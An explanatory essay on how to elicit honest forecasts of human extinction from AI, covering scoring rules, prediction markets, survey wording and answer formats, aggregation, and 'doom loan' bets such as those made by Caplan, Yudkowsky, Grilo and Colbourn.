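# How to elicit honest forecasts of human extinction from AI

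## Why ordinary bets and scores fail when the outcome is extinction

A forecast of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is one person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause the death of every human being before a stated date. A government that wants such a forecast, say to decide how strict a new law should be, has to ask people who may know more than it does, and then decide how far to trust their answers. Economists and statisticians call this kind of asking elicitation. Since the 1950s they have developed good ways of paying people to state their beliefs truthfully. Nearly all of these methods involve waiting for the outcome and then paying for accuracy, which is impossible after extinction because nobody would be alive to pay or be paid.

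### How to pay for a probability

An investor wants to know whether a project will succeed and hires an analyst, who privately puts the chance at 75%. One natural scheme is to pay the analyst in proportion to the probability they gave to what actually happened, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this as its example of a rule that rewards lying. An analyst who reports a probability r of success expects a payment proportional to 0.75 × r + 0.25 × (1 − r), or 0.25 + 0.5r. This increases with r, so the analyst does best by reporting 100%.

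A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misreport. It is a formula that pays for a probability forecast once people know the outcome, and the forecaster's expected payment is highest when they report what they believe. Economists call such a scheme incentive-compatible. There are infinitely many such rules, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021). The best known uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so the payment falls as the score rises.

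Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through a version that pays 100 × (1 − Brier score), which we can treat as dollars. If the analyst believes 75% and reports 75%, she gets $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of $81.25. Reporting 50% guarantees $75. Reporting 100% gives her a 75% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of nothing, so the expected payment is also $75. In general, a report that differs from the true belief by d lowers the expected payment by $100 × d², so only an honest report maximizes it.

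This works for a risk-neutral analyst, who cares only about the average payment. Liu and Saona point out that a sufficiently cautious analyst would take the certain $75 and report 50%. Such caution raises the reported probability of an unlikely event. The payment scheme also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the analyst whether the project succeeds or fails, which usually holds and so is rarely stated.

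### Paying only the survivors

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) illustrates the problem with a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm will not pay, so the employee cares about being accurate only if the firm survives, and in that case the most accurate report is zero. Lehmann notes that the same problem arises when experts forecast global catastrophes, since they do not care about rewards after the catastrophe.

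A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 20% might be paid under the $100 rule above. If people survive, reporting 20% earns $96 and reporting zero earns $100. If they don't, neither report earns anything, so reporting honestly can cost the forecaster $4 but can never earn more than reporting zero.

Extinction is the extreme case of something more general. Let v be the value of a dollar after the event, as a fraction of its value otherwise. In the investor's case v is 1. After a catastrophe with survivors and few shops v might be 0.1, and after extinction it is 0. A forecaster with belief p who reports r then expects a payment worth (in units of $100)

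p × v × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²].

Setting the slope of this to zero gives vp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, and so

r = vp / (vp + 1 − p).

The same result holds for every proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. The forecaster weights the payment after the event by vp and the payment otherwise by 1 − p. Dividing both weights by their sum gives the probabilities r and 1 − r, with r as derived above. The forecaster therefore has the same incentives as an honest person who believes r, and does best under a proper rule by reporting r. Using a cleverer formula or offering more money does not change this.

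The forecaster reports their true odds multiplied by v. If they believe the probability is 20%, their true odds are 1 to 4, and v = 0.1 turns those into 1 to 40, which is a report of 2.4%. If v = 0, they report zero whatever they believe.

Someone who knew v could work back from the report to the belief. But v is private, and a report of 2.4% could come from someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and has v = 0.1, someone who puts it at 71% and has v = 0.01, or someone who puts it at 2.4% and values the reward equally either way (v = 1). If v = 0, even someone who knew v could not recover the belief.

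Ordinary bets and scores fail here because the chance of payment depends on the outcome being forecast. Lehmann observes that a scoring rule still works if the asker checks only a random few of the forecasts, because a small chance of payment reduces every expected reward by the same proportion. Extinction, however, removes only the rewards that would be paid if it happened. This problem differs somewhat from the older worry that forecasters have other stakes in the event. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, showed that such stakes can distort reports under lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, but found no distortion when the forecaster values each extra dollar equally. That condition does not help here, because extinction changes what a dollar is worth.

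In practice, not everyone reports zero, and $4 is a small incentive to do so. Some users of forecasting sites have joked about entering low numbers on extinction questions because nobody will score them if everyone is dead. The formula shows only that a conventional reward encourages people to report a lower probability of extinction than they believe.

### Why a market price is no better

A prediction market replaces the paymaster with other traders. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it does not. If YES trades at 20 cents, people commonly read that as a 20% probability, reasoning that anyone with a higher estimate would buy YES until the price rose to match it.

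On an extinction market, a YES share pays out when its owner is dead, and a NO share pays $1 in every outcome where its owner is alive. Someone who believes the risk is 20% should therefore value a NO share as much as someone who believes there is no risk. Their purchases of NO should push the price of YES to zero, just as the scoring rule pushed down the reported probability.

Real prices do not go to zero because buying NO ties up money. Suppose the market runs for ten years and pays no interest, while the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. One dollar in ten years is then worth 61 cents today, so buying NO is worthwhile only when it costs less than 61 cents, which means YES is above 39 cents. If YES is below that, traders gain nothing by buying NO to push it down. Their own beliefs about extinction don't affect this threshold, because money invested elsewhere would be just as useless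 after extinction as the winnings. The range of YES prices that traders have no reason to lower runs from zero to about 5% for a one-year market and 9% for a two-year market. For a market that closes in 2100, it reaches roughly 97%, so almost any price can persist.

There is good evidence that traders pay less for contracts that lock up their money for longer. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) model a market price as the probability multiplied by a discount for locked-up money. Their main example is a contract on the exchange Polymarket that asked whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. NO traded at about 96 cents for months, which at face value implies that traders saw a 4% chance of his return that year. From contracts whose outcome was close to certain, Gebele and Matthes estimated average discounts of about 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Those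 figures are too high if traders had any real doubt about the outcomes, but the 5% used above is roughly right.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably accurate close to expiry but significantly biased for distant events, with unlikely outcomes overpriced. Part of the cause is that betting against an unlikely event takes more money, which is tied up until the market settles. If YES sells for 20 cents but should sell for 18, a trader who buys NO for 80 cents can expect to gain 2 cents. That is a 2.5% return, about what the money would earn in six months at 5% annual interest.

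How far prices drift inside the band is less clear. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated markets in which language models traded on events of known probability, some resolving in four days and others in two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Maresca takes from Page and Clemen's data. Traders put only 17% of their wealth into the two-year market and 75% into the four-day one. So the 39% is a limit on what a profit motive will correct, and prices in ordinary markets may stay well inside it.

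The usual remedy is for the exchange to pay interest. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the effect of the long wait on accuracy. Kalshi, the other large exchange, began paying it in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Polymarket pays 4% a year, but only on a short list of political markets. If an extinction market paid 4% and traders could get 5% elsewhere, the ten-year band would shrink from 39% to about 9%.

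In an extinction market, though, paying full interest would fix one defect and leave the other unchecked. Betting NO would be profitable at every YES price above zero, so the price would collapse. Because the two defects push the price in opposite directions, an extinction market's price is neither a reliable floor nor a reliable ceiling on what traders believe.

On Manifold, a site where people bet a play currency called mana, traders who bet on a distant date give up what they could win with the same mana on markets that close sooner. A LessWrong post, *probability of ai caused disaster*, collected several Manifold prices for AI wiping out humanity. Two markets on the same event, extinction before 2030, stood at 5% and 13%. Markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%. The post interprets those flat prices as a sign that traders see little danger after 2060. It is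 at least as likely that nobody thinks it worthwhile to correct the prices with bets that will not pay out for decades. A market for 2100 that James Dillard created stood at 14% in 2026, with 814 traders, but having more traders does not make a price more accurate if none of them has a reason to correct it.

The 13% came from a market designed to avoid the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction from AI is highly likely, set it to close early without an answer and return the stakes, while letting traders keep any profit they had made by buying low and selling high. Someone who bought YES could profit by selling after other traders grew more worried, so the market rewarded predicting opinion. A reader of Kendiukhov's post *ai doom markets* called markets where YES cannot pay "mana-weighted polls", which seems about right.

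### Four different problems

People who say that extinction cannot be forecast honestly often combine several objections. These need separate treatment, because a scheme that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

That nobody can collect is the problem described so far. It would be there even if the question closed next week.

Delay is a serious problem even for forecasts that don't involve extinction, such as sea level in 2100, when plenty of people will be alive to collect on their bets. Long questions tie up money and deprive forecasters of feedback they could learn from. One Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, pays according to a future poll, so survivors can collect, but they have to wait until 2100. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes two fallbacks for long-range questions. One is to extrapolate from related short-term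 forecasts and the other is to trust people who have done well on short-term questions, but both need an assumption that nobody can check in time.

Calibration is also hard to check for an event like extinction. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and checking this takes many events. Extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to score the forecast if it did. Surviving a decade is weak evidence too. A forecaster who put the decade's risk at 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and one who put it at 10% gave survival a 90% chance, so survival favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

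Even if someone were certain to survive and pay forecasters, the rarity of extinction would weaken the incentive to be honest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, calculate that an honest forecaster of an event with probability q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). If the probability is 1%, that score is 0.0099, while a forecaster who says zero expects 0.0100. Under the $100 rule, falsely reporting zero lowers the expected payment by one cent.

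The last problem is that forecasters may care how their forecasts are used. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall, and whose forecast will decide where the mayor holds a ceremony. With extinction the stakes are larger, and a campaigner may want a frightening number while a company may want a reassuring one. Suppose somebody believes 5% but reports 20% to get a law passed. Under a sound $100 scoring rule, this costs them $2.25 in expectation, and most people who want a law value it at more than that. Even a public-spirited forecaster can face a conflict. Sempere and Lawsen mention forecasts of an Ebola outbreak, where the number that saves the most lives by alarming people into action may not be the most accurate one.

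### Honesty, effort and accuracy

People who buy forecasts want them to be right, but most payment schemes are designed only to make them honest, and an honest forecaster can still be ignorant.

Liu and Saona stress that a proper scoring rule may still pay too little to make research worthwhile. For example, a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 10% might be able to spend a month on research that would move the estimate to either 5% or 15%, with equal chances. Under the $100 rule, that month's work raises the expected payment only from $91 to $91.25. The forecaster will report truthfully either way, but will sensibly skip the research. The same problem is starker when the asker offers no reward for accuracy. Lehmann remarks that a forecaster who gains nothing from being right has no selfish reason to give up anything to find out.

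A scheme can also get respectable accuracy from people who reveal nothing about their own beliefs and add no new information. Metaculus is a site where people post forecasts for points, and Sempere and Lawsen judged in 2021 that a newcomer could reach its top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question.

Effort and honesty don't guarantee accuracy either. Two diligent, truthful experts can give probabilities of extinction from AI that differ tenfold, in which case at least one is badly wrong. Paying them doesn't show which one, so anyone who uses their forecasts has to examine the evidence and reasoning as well as the incentives.

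Each of the main approaches addresses some of these difficulties. None removes a forecaster's wish to influence policy. Those that pay forecasters can at most make it expensive to act on that wish.

| Approach | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid asking | Offers no reward for accuracy | Removes the reward for reporting zero |
| Doom loans | The doubter pays now; the believer repays more later if people are still alive | Nobody can collect |
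| Interest rates and refuge tickets | Infers beliefs from how people save, or from what they pay for a place in a shelter | Nobody can collect |
| Reciprocal and proxy scoring | Scores a forecast against other people's forecasts | Nobody can collect; the answer comes too late |
| Peer prediction | Pays for a report's statistical relation to other reports | Nobody can collect; the answer comes too late |
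| Conditional and stand-in questions | Asks about a supposition, or about a lesser event that people can live to see | Nobody can collect; the event is too rare |
| Early indicators | Asks about events within a few years that should change the estimate | The answer comes too late |

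## Wording the question and asking without payment

The simplest way to avoid paying people to report zero is to offer no reward for accuracy. Most published estimates of extinction risk from AI were collected this way, and a payment scheme is worth the trouble only if it improves on unpaid asking. The answers also depend a great deal on choices the asker makes before considering incentives, starting with how to define extinction.

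### Which event

The best-known figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

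The 5% answer covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so somebody could give it while thinking that literal extinction is nearly impossible. Shortening it to "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore misleading. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is extinction. It adds that some respondents wrote in other outcomes, which suggests that extinction's share may be low.

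People who work on these risks full time also interpret such wordings in different ways. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. An average of their answers would therefore combine probabilities of different events.

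The probability of an AI takeover can be much higher than the probability of human extinction. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover, so he could honestly give either 35% or 9% for a headline about "AI doom".

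A population threshold is more precise. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to forecast hard questions, ran a tournament on existential risks that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that this threshold is demanding, since survivors in bunkers, on remote islands or in isolated tribes could easily exceed that number. With a population of 8 billion, 99.99994% of people would have to die. A reader commenting on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. If so, their answers are too high for the event as defined. Asking separately about losses of 10%, 90%, 99% and so on would show whether a forecaster distinguishes them.

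### The deadline and the cause

A question with no deadline covers the whole future. Grace and colleagues gave about a quarter of their respondents a version that added "within the next 100 years", and the median was 5%, the same as without the deadline. Researchers may think almost all the danger falls within those 100 years, or many of them may have paid little attention to the date.

The time horizon seemed to matter a lot among people who had studied the question for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, for a long structured debate. According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, the sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median forecast for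 severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group. The second question also covered major population declines and very low well-being, so the longer deadline explains only part of the increase. Still, someone who read only the 0.1% figure would conclude that the sceptics thought AI was safe.

Converting a forecast from one deadline to another requires an assumption about when the danger comes. If the yearly risk is constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 means about a 0.7% chance over the next ten years. A forecaster who expects dangerous AI systems to arrive in 2028 might put most of the 5% in those ten years. Asking for separate forecasts for several deadlines is better than converting.

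The summit question did not mention AI. One respondent attributed most of their probability of extinction to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The summit figure is therefore an estimate of extinction risk from all causes, although a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of the risk from AI.

Naming a cause creates a different problem, because it is likely to raise the answers. A third version from Grace and colleagues asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to the same outcome. Loss of control is only one of the ways advances in AI could end in extinction or disempowerment, so answers to this version should be no higher than answers to the general question. But the median was 10%, twice that of the general question. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but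 they were assigned at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different views. A specific story probably makes a disaster easier to imagine.

The asker also has to settle which disasters count as caused by AI. For example, terrorists might use a language model to design a pathogen, or two governments might start a nuclear war because one is about to build an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage. Nobody will be left after extinction to decide whether such cases count, so forecasters need to apply the same rule in advance. A workable question might be: "What is the probability that fewer than 5,000 humans will be alive on 1 January 2050, because of events that would not have happened without AI?" Permanent loss of control needs a separate question with its own definition.

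Asking experts to predict a panel's verdict changes what their number means. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%, and the institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is very unlikely. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

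### Percentages or "1 in N"

The answer format can matter more than everything above. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament. When it asked for percentages, the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

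| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A change of mind between the two surveys can't plausibly explain a ratio of 750,000. But the experiment changed both the format and the examples at once. The examples ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and such tiny numbers may have pulled the answers down. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested a next test that would show the same rare events as percentages, and show only fairly common events to people who answer in the "1 in X" format.

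The answer format may itself affect forecasts. People generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who only means "unlikely" may therefore choose whatever looks small in the format provided, which could be 2% in one survey and 1 in a million in another. Some people also misread the denominator and think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

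Most of the graduates probably had no stable number in mind, and it would be a mistake to treat the lower figure, 1 in 15 million, as their true belief. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 13,000 over 75 years. The graduates' figure is about a thousand times lower, and that natural risk doesn't include nuclear weapons or AI.

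The evidence doesn't show whether experts would do the same, which is an important gap. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, replying to those readers, expected a weaker effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. That seems right, but the effect could shrink a thousandfold and still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that a researcher who believes the probability is 0.0001% would naturally type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5%. But the college graduates seem to have done something very similar. A better argument in the FAQ is that researchers who have thought hard about the social effects of advanced AI give about the same numbers as those who haven't, or somewhat higher ones. If 5% were just a mistake by people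 unused to small probabilities, more thought should bring it down.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe a more general instability, in which people tend to ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. The institute planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds with known probabilities, and to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than, say, that of being struck by lightning. A reader suggested asking first for a rough range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then for a number within it. Until somebody shows that one format is more accurate, it makes sense to use two, show each forecaster any mismatch between their answers, such as 5% and 1 in 15 million, and ask them to resolve it.

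### Combining the answers

Five forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 23%. The forecasts can also be combined using the geometric mean of odds. Odds are p / (1 − p), so the five forecasts become about 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.25 and 9. The fifth root of their product is 0.065, which converts back to a probability of about 6%.

The median's advantage is that one odd or dishonest answer can hardly change it. If the most worried forecaster says 99.9% instead of 90%, the median remains 5%. The disadvantage is that real information is lost, since the median would also remain 5% if the forecaster at 20% changed their mind and said 80%.

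The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the five has the correct probability but has no idea which. It also suits a decision about how much to spend on prevention, where a one-in-five chance that the pessimist is right should count. But the pessimist contributes 18 of the mean's 23 percentage points. A campaigner who believed 20% but reported 90% would raise the mean by 14 points.

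An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it doubles if new evidence leads every forecaster to double their odds, which is not true of the mean. But it is very sensitive to tiny forecasts, the ones people are worst at giving. Changing the lowest forecast from 0.1% to 0.001% cuts the result from 6% to 2.5%, while the mean barely changes. A single forecast of zero makes the result zero. Answers to the AI researcher survey ranged from 0% to 100%, so anyone combining them this way must first replace the extremes with something like 0.01% and 99.99%, and that choice affects the result.

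The median is the safest of the three for a published headline, because it is the hardest for advocates to move. An official weighing costs and benefits should also look at the mean and at which respondents contribute most to it. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

### Whom to ask, and what they answer

Recent surveys have produced very different medians:

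| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | None | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 912 college graduates | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
| US public, surveyed by Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI | 2100 | About 15% |
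| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | None | 10% |

The safety leaders' mean was 34%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They are the most recent human group here and probably the best informed about the arguments, but they are the most heavily selected, because people rarely build a career on reducing a risk they consider negligible. Critics added that the invitations favoured one intellectual circle, and some attendees had read memos on the subject before answering. The published figures cover only people who agreed to share their answers. 25% is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe, and most of the selection probably pushes it upward.

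Grace and colleagues have a much broader sample, but their figures are now three years old, and AI has advanced enormously since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote its FAQ. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but people could hold that view whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Verbal scales also leave the probability unclear. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans in a September 2026 poll saw a "moderate" risk of that outcome, but some may have meant 2% and others a much higher figure.

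Grace and colleagues contacted roughly 20,000 researchers for *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), but only 15% took part. One reader objected that unconcerned researchers may not have bothered to open the survey. Roughly 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If such people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share among researchers would be only about 18%.

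AI Impacts has a good reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the full sample, so people drawn in by a special interest in the subject cannot be producing it. But this agreement supports a different criticism, that 5% may be what researchers write when they want a small number that isn't zero.

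Language models cost less to survey than people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the general question from the researchers' survey. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' agreement with the researchers offers limited support for the human estimates, because 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Adding the models to a pool of human forecasts would partly count the human forecasts twice. However, more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which simple copying doesn't obviously explain.

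### Is it enough just to ask?

The case for asking without payment is stronger than economists usually think. Forecasters who aren't paid for accuracy have no financial reason to report zero. They also have no payment formula to understand or scheme to game. One experiment, described in the section on peer prediction, even found that unpaid players were more truthful than paid ones. AI Impacts pays its respondents $50 for taking part, whatever they answer. This helps recruit people who don't care about the subject, without giving anyone a reason to distort their forecast.

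The most serious objection to asking without payment is that respondents may put in too little effort. The researchers' survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament reported spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single question about pandemics. Even though the tournament offered prizes, 51% of its experts dropped out. The section on reciprocal scoring returns to this trade-off and discusses a 2021 experiment that included an unpaid control group.

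Concern for reputation can also bias a forecast. In September 2026 a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). A named estimate like this may make its author less popular in one circle and more popular in another, so the direction of the bias depends on whose opinion they care about. Anonymity removes most of that pressure but prevents readers from checking whether the forecaster knows the subject. A sensible compromise is for the organiser to verify each person's identity and publish the answers without names.

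Anonymity does not deter respondents to an unpaid survey from exaggerating their forecasts to promote a cause. A working scoring rule would at least penalize the exaggeration. Some people also influence the result by not responding. When AI Impacts asked people who had not responded to its 2024 survey why, only twelve replied, but two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

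AI Impacts claims only that its numbers refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that they justify a more careful investigation. The surveys support both claims, but a government can't use them to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%, because changing the wording can double the median and, at least among the public, changing the format can divide it by hundreds of thousands.

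## Paying first: doom loans

A bet on extinction becomes possible if the person who doubts that AI will kill everyone pays now, and the person who expects it repays a larger sum later if people are still alive. A believer who turns out to be right has had the use of the money and never repays it. Someone who only pretends to expect extinction must eventually repay with interest, so exaggerating costs them money, as it would not if they were simply asked for a forecast without payment. The arrangement is effectively a loan from the doubter to the believer, so "doom loan" is a fair description.

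### From gold to "uninsurance"

Yudkowsky proposed an early version in 2007. He imagined two people who disagree about when gold will become worthless, one saying 2020 and the other 2030. The one who says 2030 pays the other an ounce of gold a year until 2020, and after that the other pays back two ounces a year. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would produce an estimated date for the end of the world as we know it, whether AI destroyed the world or improved it beyond recognition.

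The economist Robin Hanson replied that the market would only reveal interest rates. People may promise two ounces later for one ounce now because they are impatient, because they expect to be richer, or because they think nobody will be alive to collect. The price reflects all three motives, and Hanson thought they would be very hard to separate. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added a note to his proposal saying so.

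Another economist, Garett Jones, revived the idea on Econlib (2012) under the name "uninsurance". A believer in doom could collect a premium now and pay out only if the disaster didn't happen, the reverse of ordinary insurance. Jones suggested that someone who took $1 today might have to promise $2 in 12 years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. He thought the hard part would be convincing a lender that the believer would pay.

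### The bets people have made

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under their terms the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If either man dies, his heirs take over his side of the bet.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the largest of these loans. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal welfare over AI safety, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In return Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, promised €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He would pay it to Grilo or to an organisation Grilo chooses, most likely an animal charity.

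*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a similar arrangement that Colbourn made in March 2025 with a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. This lender gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each instalment only if more than a billion people are alive when it falls due.

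Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had found no other takers for his 2017 offer until Colbourn accepted it. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

None of the three bets has come due. Colbourn must pay Grilo in January 2028, and both of Caplan's loans run until 2030. The first instalment under the 2025 deed fell due in July 2026, but neither party seems to have said publicly what happened.

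Many people have offered to lend. Under Grilo's post, several readers offered to bet against Colbourn, for amounts from $100 to six figures. A reader of the 2025 post offered to repeat that arrangement at half the size. Borrowers are much harder to find, and Colbourn is the borrower in three of the four deals. The loans therefore involve only two borrowers, far too few to show what people worried about AI generally believe.

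### What the borrower's signature reveals

Suppose a borrower receives L now and must repay R after T years if people survive. They put the probability of doom by then at p. Let r be the yearly interest that would persuade them to wait for money if they were certain to survive. To them, L today is worth as much as L(1 + r)^T on the repayment date, and they expect to repay (1 − p)R. The loan is worth taking if the first amount is larger, which means

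p > 1 − L(1 + r)^T / R.

For the 2017 bet, T is 13 years. If Yudkowsky would need a return of 2% a year above inflation to wait for his money, $100 in 2017 was worth as much to him as $129 in 2030. Owing $200 is then a good deal only if he thinks the chance he will have to pay it is below 65%, so he must put the chance of doom above 35%. If he would need 5%, the $100 was worth as much as $189, and a 6% chance of doom is enough. At 5.5%, the loan breaks even for someone who puts the chance of doom at zero.

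| Loan | Paid now | Owed if people survive | Real interest per year | Break-even belief if r = 2% | Break-even belief if r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan to Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 after 13 years | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo to Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after 3.67 years | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan to Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 after just under 4 years | At least 19% | About 46% | About 40% |

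The shorter loans are much more informative, because interest has less time to accumulate and plausible values of r make less difference. The real interest on the 2025 deed is about 21% a year, as it is on Grilo's bet. Colbourn repays only 1.5 times what he received under the deed, but he repays part of it sooner.

Even the short loans only give a lower limit on the borrower's probability of doom. Someone who thought doom by 2028 was 50% likely and someone who thought it 99% likely would both accept Grilo's terms. To learn more, an asker would have to offer the same person a range of repayments and find the largest they would accept.

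That would still work badly for low probabilities. Take a four-year loan of $100 to someone with r = 5%. They should agree to repay at most about $122 if they see no risk, or about $128 if they put the risk at 5%. But someone who sees no risk and has r = 6.4% should also agree to repay up to about $128. An asker would therefore have to know the borrower's r to within about one percentage point to tell a 5% risk from none.

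### What the lender's money reveals

The lender's side reveals even less. Let d be the chance that the borrower fails to pay even though people survive. If the lender would otherwise invest the money at a yearly return g, the loan is better when

(1 − d)R > L(1 + g)^T.

The condition no longer depends on the chance of doom, and the same was true for traders on an extinction market. A lender who thought doom was 50% likely could therefore make the same loan for the same reasons as one who thought it was impossible.

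This is essentially how Grilo decided. Global stocks have returned about 5% a year after inflation, so €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 over the life of the bet. Colbourn promised to double it, so Grilo would come out ahead if at least 60% of the promised money arrived, and expected about 90% of the potential benefits. Caplan similarly described his 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

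If the lender would otherwise spend the money now, their belief matters, and they should accept only if p is below 1 − L(1 + r)^T / ((1 − d)R). With r at 5% and a 90% chance of repayment, this threshold is about 34% for Grilo's bet. At most, the bet shows that Colbourn put the risk above 40% and Grilo put it below 34%. Grilo's estimate was one in ten million per year, but someone who put the risk at 30% could have taken the same side.

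### Ordinary loans are better bets

Several people raised a sharper form of Hanson's objection against Colbourn's bet. Nobody has to repay a bank after extinction either, so if a bank charges less interest than the doom loan, the borrower should use the bank instead, however likely they think extinction is.

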